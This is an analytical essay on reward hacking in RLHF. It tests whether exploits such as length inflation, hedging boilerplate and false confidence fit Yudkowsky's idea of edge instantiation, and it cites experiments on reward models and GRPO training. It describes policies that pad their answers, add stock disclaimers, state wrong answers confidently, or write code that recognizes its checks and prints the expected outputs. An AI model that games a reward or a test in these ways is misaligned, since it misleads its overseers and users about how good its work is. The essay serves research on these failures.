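# Exploits of learned reward models as cases of edge instantiation

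## Edge instantiation and how a reward model is trained

Edge instantiation is the tendency for the highest-scoring solution to a stated goal to be an extreme, unintended case of that goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher and writer, described the idea in Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment last edited in March 2016. He was concerned with future machines far more capable than people, but a milder version of the same setup has since become routine in training language models. Developers collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, train a second neural network (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to get a high score from it. Language models have learned to raise their scores without giving better answers, through greater length, stock hedges, false confidence, pet words and even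 gibberish. Here, an exploit is any feature of answers that raises the reward model's score without making the answer better.

People often call such exploits edge instantiation. Whether they are depends on the term's definition, which is more specific than a measure diverging from what it is meant to measure.

### The definition and its relatives

Yudkowsky considers an outcome X that someone has in mind and a scoring function F that seems like it should score X highly. He argues that on many classes of problem, the solution that maximizes F lies at an extreme edge of the solution space, and a person would judge it a very unnatural instance of X or not an instance at all. He applies this to most goals that people might try to "formalize or teach", so it covers goals that a machine learns from examples as well as goals that a programmer writes down.

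Edge instantiation falls within two broader ideas. The first is perverse instantiation, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a machine satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* give his example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and manipulates their facial muscles or neurochemistry. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a narrower class of these cases, in which a designer picks a goal U believing that it peaks around some nice options X, but an option X′ that the designer never imagined scores higher. X′ could be anything the designer overlooked, even something ordinary, whereas edge instantiation also predicts where X′ will be.

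The prediction rests on two premises. The first is the orthogonality thesis, roughly the view that a capable optimizer can have almost any goal, so skill at maximizing does not by itself make a machine do what its designers meant. The second is that human values are complex. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the most extreme solution under that description would also be the best one.

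### Smiling faces

The standard example comes from a long dispute with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued against governing intelligent machines by laws, because laws are ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine might look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour produced it. He also warned in that column against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, which might reward the machine for the deaths of unhappy people.

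Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would end up filling the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. An earlier version of the objection, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in an email, had "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" instead of smiley faces. It also included the point that the scheme would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the physical ability to replace people with mannequins.

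Hibbard thought this absurd. Hibbard (2006) wrote to a mailing list that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, people will also be able to build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than humans do, and tiny pictures will not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy would be unable to tell a smiley from a face.

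Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the difficulty applies to learning from labelled examples in general, and that a bigger network would not remove it. Early on, the machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody ever shows it one labelled "not a smile". In his essay *Magical Categories*, he develops the argument more fully, imagining a training set with three smiles on one side and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car on the other. The machine later encounters new things, including a galaxy, a nanofactory and a molecular smiley face. A concept that counts the molecular face as a smile and one that excludes it both fit every label in the training set. The machine can easily tell the two kinds of image apart because their pixels differ, but nothing in the pixels shows which side the person wanted the molecular face on.

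He also counts the possibilities to show how little the examples narrow them down. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. Each newly labelled image rules out half of the remaining sortings, but a vast number still fit after any realistic number of labels. Which one the learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others.

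This resolves the contradiction that Hibbard alleged, since a learner can notice a difference without treating it as disqualifying, but it does not show that a learner will misclassify the molecular face. The number of bad concepts that fit the data is not the probability that a given network will learn one, and Yudkowsky says that the outcome depends on how the machine performs induction. The outcome for any particular network would have to be tested by experiment.

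*Magical Categories* makes a further argument that holds even if Hibbard is right about recognition. Suppose the machine learns exactly the concept "smile" that its teachers had. Once it is powerful enough, it can still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. The problem is that a smile was never quite what anyone wanted. Hibbard later conceded something close to this in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he wrote that his machine would modify humans to satisfy them more easily, and called the smiley-face argument moot in light of that.

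The original example of edge instantiation concerned a learned goal. The Arbital entry describes the machine as learning from pictures of smiling people, but Hibbard's plan also included voices and body language. In his design, a simpler network learns what people approve of, designers freeze it, and a more capable network then learns to behave in ways the frozen network scores highly. Developers now use reward models in roughly the same way.

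### Why extremes, and why patches fail

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the mechanism in general terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He writes that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

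The smiley faces show how this happens. Say the machine has a quantity of matter M and each smiling face uses an amount m. It can then make

N = M / m

faces. The goal mentions only N. Nobody told the machine anything about m, but N grows as m shrinks, so the maximum comes at the smallest m that still counts as a face. Size goes to an extreme because it trades off against the thing that counts. Russell's "often" matters here, since a variable with no connection to the score at all has no pressure on it and can stay wherever it happens to be. Nor does every scoring function have its maximum at an edge. A function that falls away on both sides of four buckets of water peaks at four buckets.

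Yudkowsky's other example comes from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, intending it to add four buckets of water and then shut down safely, but the agent floods the workplace. In the crudest version, the agent's goal function increases with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four.

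If the designer forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it stays under the limit by building other agents that flood the room. If the designer instead makes the goal worth 1 when the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, the agent gets no credit for extra water but still benefits from making success more certain. It can raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by refilling the cauldron again and again, with copies of itself standing by in case one breaks. The designer might then accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the room also meets that standard, and the agent will prefer it to four buckets if just one stage of its planning ranks options by a measure that favors the flood. Yudkowsky suggests a routine that tries to save disk space as an example of such a stage.

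These are thought experiments, so a sceptic can fairly object that their author decides how each repair fails. Yudkowsky calls the problem's resistance to patches a hypothesis. He also lists possible solutions: a goal that covers everything people care about, leaving no variable of value unconstrained; an optimizer limited at every stage to solutions that people would find unremarkable; or an agent that avoids large effects of any kind. He thinks all of these are hard, and that simple prohibitions can't replace them.

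### Four tests

The entry yields four claims that one can check against an actual exploit. The table gives the evidence that would count each way.

| Test | The exploit passes if | The exploit fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum is extreme | The top-scoring answers lie far outside the normal range, and people reject them | The score peaks inside the normal range, so that going further costs points |
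| This is systematic, not chance | Search ends at one extreme or another run after run, for a reason one could give in advance | Top-scoring answers are strange no more often than a random pick among answers that meet the stated goal |
| Patches move it to another extreme | Developers penalize one exploit, and further training brings out a different extreme | Answers return to normal and stay normal under continued training |
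| Wider search makes it worse | The score keeps rising as the search grows while people judge the answers worse | People's judgements level off or go on improving along with the score |

The first test is hard to apply because training usually stops well short of the maximum score. If a model's answers have grown by half, that shows that training for a higher score makes answers longer, but not where the score peaks. The highest-scoring answer might be a tolerable one of moderate length.

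Yudkowsky uses the word "systematic" because edge instantiation implies that strange readings of an instruction turn up reliably, since they score highest. Not every run has to reach the same one. He is ruling out an easier explanation, that the instruction was ambiguous and the machine happened on a reading the instruction's author had not thought of. If that were so, most readings would be unremarkable and a strange one would be bad luck.

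The claim about patches comes from a companion idea to edge instantiation. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a decision rule that ranks X highest. When someone adds a penalty meant to exclude everything inside X, the next-best option is the most similar thing that escapes the penalty. The agents that the 50-kilogram agent builds are an example. Testing the claim on a real reward model requires looking at what training does after the patch, and a patch that only shrinks an exploit is weak evidence for or against the claim.

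"Wider search" can mean two things, and either can happen without the other. A system can search its existing options harder, through more training or more attempts, or it can gain new options, as when a machine acquires the means to build molecular faces. Most experiments with reward models vary the first. They typically find over-optimization, which means training past the point where a rising reward-model score stops bringing better answers.

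Yudkowsky holds that edge instantiation is much less severe in less advanced agents, and that early cases may look mild and easy to patch. A language model's failure on all four tests would therefore not refute his forecast about far more capable machines, and passing them would support it only partly. The tests can settle only whether the exploits people have found in reward models have the structure he described.

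### From comparisons to a score

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers show people a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. The raters follow written guidelines that typically mix several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The reward model is a language model that developers adapt to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number. They train it only on the raters' choices, without specifying the correct number for any answer.

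The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians use to turn the results of paired contests into ratings. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 4 about 98%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each choice. If the rater chose A and A led by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. If A trailed by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the network's weights much harder.

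The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. A difference measures how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. Suppose 88% of raters slightly prefer answers that end with a neat summary, and 88% of raters also prefer a correct proof to a flawed one. The formula gives both features the same 2 points. Training a language model to maximize the score therefore rewards the summary as much as the proof, and the summary is much easier to write.

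The formula also sets no maximum score or point at which an answer is good enough. When raters all agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, however wide it already is. In the cauldron example, a reward model is closer to a goal that scores the amount of water than to one that scores only whether the cauldron is full. In practice, though, a trained network's scores may flatten out or turn down.

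### Training against the score

Training a language model against a reward model of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model being trained is called the policy. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (often Proximal Policy Optimization) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model usually stays fixed during this process.

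Developers seldom let the policy chase the score freely. They keep a copy of it from before this training, the reference model, and penalize the policy for straying from the copy. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy writes to it, E[r(x, y)] is the average score of such answers, and π_ref is the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π(y given x) divided by π_ref(y given x). The number β sets the price of straying.

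Suppose the policy has become 100 times as likely as the reference model to give a certain answer. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so when β is 0.1 the deduction is 0.46, much less than the gain from an exploit that adds 2 points of reward. When β is 1, the deduction is 4.6, which is more than the exploit adds. The objective has an exact solution, which matters for how strongly training optimizes the reward model's score.

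Among the solutions on Yudkowsky's list, the KL penalty most resembles limited optimization, because it keeps the policy near text that the reference model might have written anyway. But the penalty depends on how improbable an answer is, not on how bad it is. It is small for padding that the reference model already produced fairly often and large for gibberish, though a high enough score can outweigh even a large penalty.

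Best-of-n selection applies the same pressure without any training. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means a wider search, so varying n is a convenient way to study how quality changes as the search grows.

### Two ways for the score to be wrong

A reward model's scores are a proxy for raters' choices, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of an answer. An exploit can arise from a flaw in either proxy.

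Learned rater bias is an exploit that works because the reward model has correctly learned a mistaken preference of its raters. For example, raters with no training in pharmacology might have a minute to compare a hesitant but correct answer about a drug interaction with an assured but wrong one. If 73% of them pick the assured answer, and the same happens across many such questions, an accurate reward model will add about 1 point for an assured tone. More comparisons from the same people would only measure the bias more exactly. This resembles Yudkowsky's machine that learns "smile" perfectly, but the mistake there was choosing smiles as the target, while here it comes from the limits on what the raters could check.

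Extrapolation error is an exploit that works because the reward model scores unfamiliar text in a way its raters never would. The molecular smiley face would be the pure case if a network did count it as a smile. An experiment by Christian and colleagues provides examples of real networks' errors on unfamiliar text. They used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had ten open-source reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply. (A token is a word or fragment of text that the network handles as a unit.) Those vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including bits of computer code and different kinds of blank space, and no group of raters has compared more than a small fraction of them as answers to anything.

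One small model, with 2 billion parameters, put "LOVE" near the top at 4.56 and "HOPE" at 4.16. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that 60% of raters would choose love, which seems reasonable. At the bottom, the same model gave "killers" −9.31 and "pathologist" −9.25. Taken at face value, those scores predict that people asked to name the greatest thing ever would split almost evenly between the two. A policy gains nothing from an error among the low scores, because training moves it towards high ones. But Christian and colleagues also found that, across the models, more frequent tokens were scored too highly, and a policy could exploit that kind of error.

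The two sources are not always easy to separate. The same experiment found that reward models systematically gave lower scores to references to certain identity groups, among them "Black people" and "Jews", and the paper suggests that training for harmlessness may be responsible. Plausibly, raters rejected hateful answers, which name the groups they target, and the reward models learned to penalize the names. In that case, the error arose from how the models generalized from sound judgments. If some of the raters disliked any mention of the groups, part of the effect would be learned rater bias.

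A direct test is to show the high-scoring text to the people who supplied the comparisons. If they choose it too, the reward model has learned their preferences faithfully, but if they find it ridiculous, the model has extrapolated wrongly. Disagreement between reward models is weaker evidence of extrapolation error, because models trained on the same raters' comparisons should share those raters' biases but can score strange text differently. Christian and colleagues found large differences between models with similar training, sometimes from the same developer.

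Exploits of coded tests differ from exploits of raters' mistakes and of a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text. When developers reward a model for writing a program that passes a fixed set of checks, the model may write one that recognizes the checks and prints the expected outputs. The checks run exactly as written, but their author left something out.

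## Length inflation

Language models usually write longer answers after RLHF than before it. Sometimes the longer answer is better because it includes a step or caveat that the shorter one left out. The extra length counts as an exploit only when it adds no useful content like this.

### From a mild preference to a longer answer

Length inflation starts in the comparisons used to train reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three datasets of such comparisons. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to open-ended questions. Stack pairs answers from the Stack Exchange forums and treats the one with more upvotes as the winner. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one of them worse. Always guessing that the longer answer won would be right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The bias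 toward longer answers is strongest in RLCD, where no person compared the answers, so human taste can't explain all of it.

A 55.7% preference for the longer answer is slight, equivalent under the Bradley–Terry formula to a score advantage of about 0.23 points. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained relied on length more than this would suggest. For each prompt, they drew eight answers and measured the correlation between length and score, which was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

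They attribute this to the reward models' difficulty in learning anything else. The WebGPT model picked the preferred answer in only 61.5% of new pairs. Over repeated passes through the training data, it gave most pairs almost equal scores. When it scored two answers far apart, the longer one was usually the preferred answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter one was preferred. Length can correlate strongly with the score while adding few points, as long as little else affects the score. Training still pushes a policy toward whatever raises the score, even if the effect is small.

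Length inflation is partly learned rater bias, at least to the extent that raters chose longer answers that were no better. The rest comes from the reward model relying on length as an easy cue. That is not extrapolation error either, since the text is ordinary.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that surface features such as verbosity are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training to raise the score shifts the policy towards them. One of the WebGPT questions asks why adults don't roll out of bed. Before training, the policy answered in a sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it wrote a long paragraph that added discomfort, the danger of falling and various medical conditions, then concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. On a question about which mixture a magnet could separate, training made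 the answer longer but also corrected it. The untrained policy chose paper cups and plastic cups, while the trained one chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then went on to discuss glass, cups, sand and salt.

The KL penalty does little to stop padding. Suppose the reference model would end its answer at a certain point half the time. A policy that always adds another sentence there increases the KL term by ln 2, or about 0.69. Singhal and colleagues set β to 0.04, so the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.03 points. The sentence itself adds almost nothing to the penalty if the reference model might have written it. Their WebGPT policy gained 0.82 points of reward, nearly all of it through length, while its answers grew by 130 tokens. At that rate, a 25-token sentence gains about 0.16 points, five times what the penalty deducts.

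### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against each reward model. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared scores within each bin before and after training. If the policy had learned to write better answers, its scores should have risen within each bin.

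When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the reward gain from training remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure probably understates the effect of length, because those answers started close to the 256-token limit and had little room to grow. The WebGPT figure is also unreliable, because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on policies trained with three times the KL penalty. The remaining share was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack.

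They next threw out the learned reward model and rewarded length alone, using

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. This reward knows nothing about content. A panel of 12 prompted language models, standing in for human judges, preferred the resulting answers to the reference model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained against the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

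The judges do not seem to have preferred answers just for being long. Picking the longest of eight answers from the reference model produced longer text than the length-only policy on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training for length without a KL penalty also produced longer answers on those datasets, and won 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more descriptive text. If so, some of the benefit of RLHF in these experiments was real, but the learned reward models contributed almost nothing to it that a word count could not.

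These were small models with weak reward models, so the result is best read as a finding about systems of that time. A stronger reward model could still have the same flaw while also teaching the policy something useful.

### The same gain without the length

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested a case of this kind by training the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, with thinking mode turned off, against Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, here eight. GRPO then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

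Their remedy, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, changes the reward R of each answer to

R / (1 + α · ℓ / ℓ̄),

where ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength of the correction. Earlier methods mostly subtracted a penalty for length. Subtraction lets a policy raise its reward just by being brief, however bad the answer, and in Li and colleagues' tests the answers shrank rapidly and task performance fell at every penalty strength they tried. Division removes that shortcut. An answer with a reward near zero gains next to nothing by being short, so brevity pays only when the answer is already good.

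In the chat experiments α was 0.00133, so an answer of average length loses 0.13% of its reward and one twice as long loses 0.27%. A correction this small can matter because of two other steps. Li and colleagues first converted each score into a number between 0 and 1, according to how far the answer beat a fixed reference answer. Once a policy comfortably beats the reference answers, all eight rewards in a group are close to 1. GRPO then divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. The correction would then act mainly as a tie-breaker between good answers, and would matter more as training went on. Consistent with this, answer lengths rose at first and later fell, whereas they rose throughout under standard training.

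The table gives the score and average answer length in tokens on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. Li and colleagues used Arena-Hard-Auto without correcting for length. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is meant to remove the advantage longer answers have with the judge.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
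| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Standard training doubled the length of the 8B model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto and raised its score by 13.4 points. Training with the rescaled reward lengthened the answers by 7 tokens and raised the score by 15.6 points. The extra 1,165 tokens from standard training therefore gave no scoring advantage, even though the judge did not correct for length.

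The smaller model is a clearer case of harm. Under standard training it gained 19.2 points on Arena-Hard-Auto but fell from 40.1 to 33.9 on AlpacaEval. A developer who looked only at the first benchmark would have seen a large improvement. Language models did all the judging, so these results don't directly measure what people would prefer, but they are good evidence that the doubling was an exploit and not something better answers required.

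### Growth that comes from the loss

Reinforcement learning can also lengthen answers when nothing in the reward favours length, because of how the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is averaged. In its usual form, GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers. Each token is therefore weighted by its answer's reward, measured against the group average, divided by the answer's length.

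Suppose a wrong answer of 100 tokens and another of 1,000 each receive a total push of −1, divided evenly among their tokens. Each token of the short answer gets −0.01, and each token of the long one gets −0.001. Training discourages the short answer ten times as strongly per token, so wrong answers gradually get longer. Among right answers, training favours short ones because it encourages each of their tokens more.

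Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and tested a correction called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and drops the division by the group's standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew under both methods while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, they kept growing under standard GRPO but largely stopped under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on test problems much shorter.

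The problem also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization, including trl, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, and verl, which Li and colleagues used.

It is less clear how much this matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a policy's outputs should get shorter when most of its answers are right and longer when most are wrong. It argues that these two tendencies roughly cancel in GRPO, so the effect is "not very significant", but that the effect is stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to school maths problems had grown modestly, from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while right answers stayed at 212. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method also produced longer outputs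 when it learned from wrong answers as well as right ones.

The most direct way to tell whether length growth comes from the reward or the loss is to change one and keep the other fixed.

When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness, longer answers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.3, and training a policy against it did not lengthen answers. They also removed Stack pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. A policy trained against the resulting reward model averaged 148 tokens per answer, compared with 203 for the reference model, and the simulated judges preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. Any bias in the loss should have been present in these runs too, so that bias alone is unlikely to explain why answers grew longer in the other runs.

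Liu and colleagues changed the divisor while keeping the reward fixed, but they used a maths checker. Repeating their experiment with a learned reward model would measure how much of the length growth in RLHF comes from the loss. Li and colleagues' published loss does not divide by answer length, so if their code matches the formula, averaging did not contribute to the doubling. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO and a maths checker, and its average answer length changed by between −16% and +25% depending on the benchmark. That was a different model on a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive. The success of the rescaled reward is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correction for length would counteract growth from any cause.

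Looking at which answers get longer also helps to separate the two causes. A reward that favours length lengthens the answers that score well, while averaging lengthens the ones that score badly. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracks the difference in length between right and wrong answers during training. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's averaging, wrong answers were much longer than right ones. Hard questions draw both longer answers and more mistakes, so the useful measure is how this gap changes during training. In *R²PO*, wrong answers were already 70 tokens longer than right ones before training began.

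Before training, developers can check how strongly length and score correlate among the reference model's answers. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, every successful training run that started with a clearly positive correlation produced longer answers.

### Does length go to an extreme?

Length closely fits Russell's observation. Nobody specified how long an answer should be, the score happened to rise with length, and training made answers longer. Length has the same role here as smallness in the molecular smiley faces example.

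There is strong evidence that length inflation is systematic. Answers grew longer on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets. Where training worked, they also grew with every change tried to prevent it, including a stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty on length and a rule that left out long answers. Both of Li and colleagues' models showed the same pattern with a much newer reward model. The same happens in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO lengthened WebGPT answers from 100 to 164 tokens, and *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) treats the growth as exploitation too. An ambiguous instruction that happened to produce different behavior in different runs would not create such a regular pattern, so length passes the second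 test with respect to direction.

The first test is whether the top-scoring answer lies far outside the normal range. An answer of 2,343 tokens is very roughly 1,800 words, which is long for a chat reply, but people routinely write and read texts of that length, and it is still clearly an answer. We can also infer little about the maximum from it, because Li and colleagues stopped after 400 steps, when answers were still getting longer and the upper limit was 4,096 tokens.

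Singhal and colleagues report that the policy they trained on Stack tended to write "unboundedly long" answers, even though they had doubled the library's usual limit to 256 tokens. Its answers averaged 257 tokens, so practically every one ran until the limit cut it off. The WebGPT policy trained under a limit of 156 tokens, then wrote 230 on average when allowed 256.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always push answers to the length limit. *PAEC* (2026) describes training on reasoning problems with a limit of 3,072 tokens, where an answer cut off before its conclusion usually earned no reward. This discouraged long answers, and the share that ran over the limit fell during training from about a tenth at the start. A reward model may not discourage them in the same way, because it can give a good score to an answer that breaks off in the middle.

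The Stack run therefore documents a policy, trained against a learned reward model, that no longer ended its answers on its own. An answer that never ends would be an extreme, but the run cut answers off at 256 tokens, which is under 200 words, so we don't know what the policy would have written next. The reward model's score might have kept rising for thousands of tokens, or it might have peaked at 400. To find out, someone would have to score longer and longer answers until the score stopped rising, then ask people whether they would accept the answer at the peak. Without that evidence, length has not passed the first test.

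## Hedging boilerplate and confident falsehoods

RLHF usually makes answers longer, but it has made some sound less confident and others more confident. OpenAI's first instruction-following models sometimes hedged on questions with clear answers, while later models from several companies stated wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

Hedging and a confident tone can both be exploits. A hedge is appropriate when an answer may well be wrong but is padding when the answer is almost certainly right, while a confident tone is appropriate only in the second case. A policy can easily produce either wording, but using it well is harder because that requires some estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

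### Raters told to reward humility

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions, sometimes hedged too much. Given a simple question, a model might reply that there was no single answer and offer several, even when the context made one of them fairly clearly right. They suspected this was partly because they had asked raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning candour about the limits of what one knows. The raters may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference.

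They only suspected this. Confirming it would require training a second reward model on the same answers, but with ratings from people who had not been asked to reward humility.

OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT also lists direct feedback on specific examples and informal conversations as influences on the raters' data. OpenAI checked whether the models had merely learned particular raters' tastes, and found that people who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate as those who had. But an overall preference can't show whether either group liked the hedges.

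*Introducing ChatGPT*, OpenAI's launch post of November 2022, describes a related problem in ChatGPT, which was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as restating that it is a language model trained by OpenAI. The post attributes this to over-optimization and biases in the training data, since trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. A preference for length doesn't explain why the model added those particular phrases. If the trainers also had reason to reward humility, a stock disclaimer would have satisfied both preferences.

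### A bias against doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite problem in models available to the public in 2023. The paper calls wording that expresses certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's…") a strengthener and wording that expresses doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's…") a weakener. Plain statements contain neither. Nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic answered 284 multiple-choice questions under 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to express how certain it was. Strengtheners appeared in 20% of answers and weakeners in 14%. Answers with strengtheners were correct only 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The wording therefore carried some information, but much less than a reader would assume.

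To find the source of this, Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, although the chat versions had gone through both fine-tuning on example answers and RLHF.

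They then tested an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The prompts asked for the capital of a country, and the responses were opening phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

The human comparisons behind this reward model show a much weaker preference. In the four datasets used to train it, weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

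If 9% means a split of roughly 54.5% to 45.5%, the raters' dislike of hedging is worth about 0.18 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model's gap between plain statements and weakeners was 5.89 points, which corresponds to raters choosing the plain statement 99.7% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a hedge was usually a few words in a longer answer in the datasets but nearly the whole response in the test. Raters would seldom have compared fragments like these, so part of the penalty may be extrapolation error added to a small bias the model learned from raters.

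The scores also suggest that the maximum isn't extreme. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, along with the first few words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on answers that began with a strengthener nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements about as often. When the answer began with a weakener, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. So a plain statement already sounds sure to readers. Adding "I'm 100% certain" makes the claim more emphatic but lowers this reward model's score by 3.2 points, so the score peaks at a plain statement, which is the most ordinary way to answer a question. On the first of the four tests, that counts against overconfidence as a case of edge instantiation.

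An ordinary tone can still do harm. In a longer game of 50 rounds, with feedback after each, one version of the AI system gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20. In the later rounds, when its tone was reliable again, participants averaged 86% accuracy, compared with 97% for those whose system was well calibrated throughout. Another group saw five needless hedges instead of the confident errors and recovered to 98%. Raters prefer false confidence, even though it did more lasting damage than needless hedging.

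### Why the habit becomes indiscriminate

A short calculation shows why either preference can produce boilerplate. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, and suppose that raters can check it. They reward a hedge on a wrong answer with a points and penalize a hedge on a right answer by b points. On average, hedging then changes the score by

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is positive only when p is below a / (a + b). If a and b are equal, hedging pays when the answer is more likely wrong than right. A policy trained on such ratings has a reason to hedge selectively.

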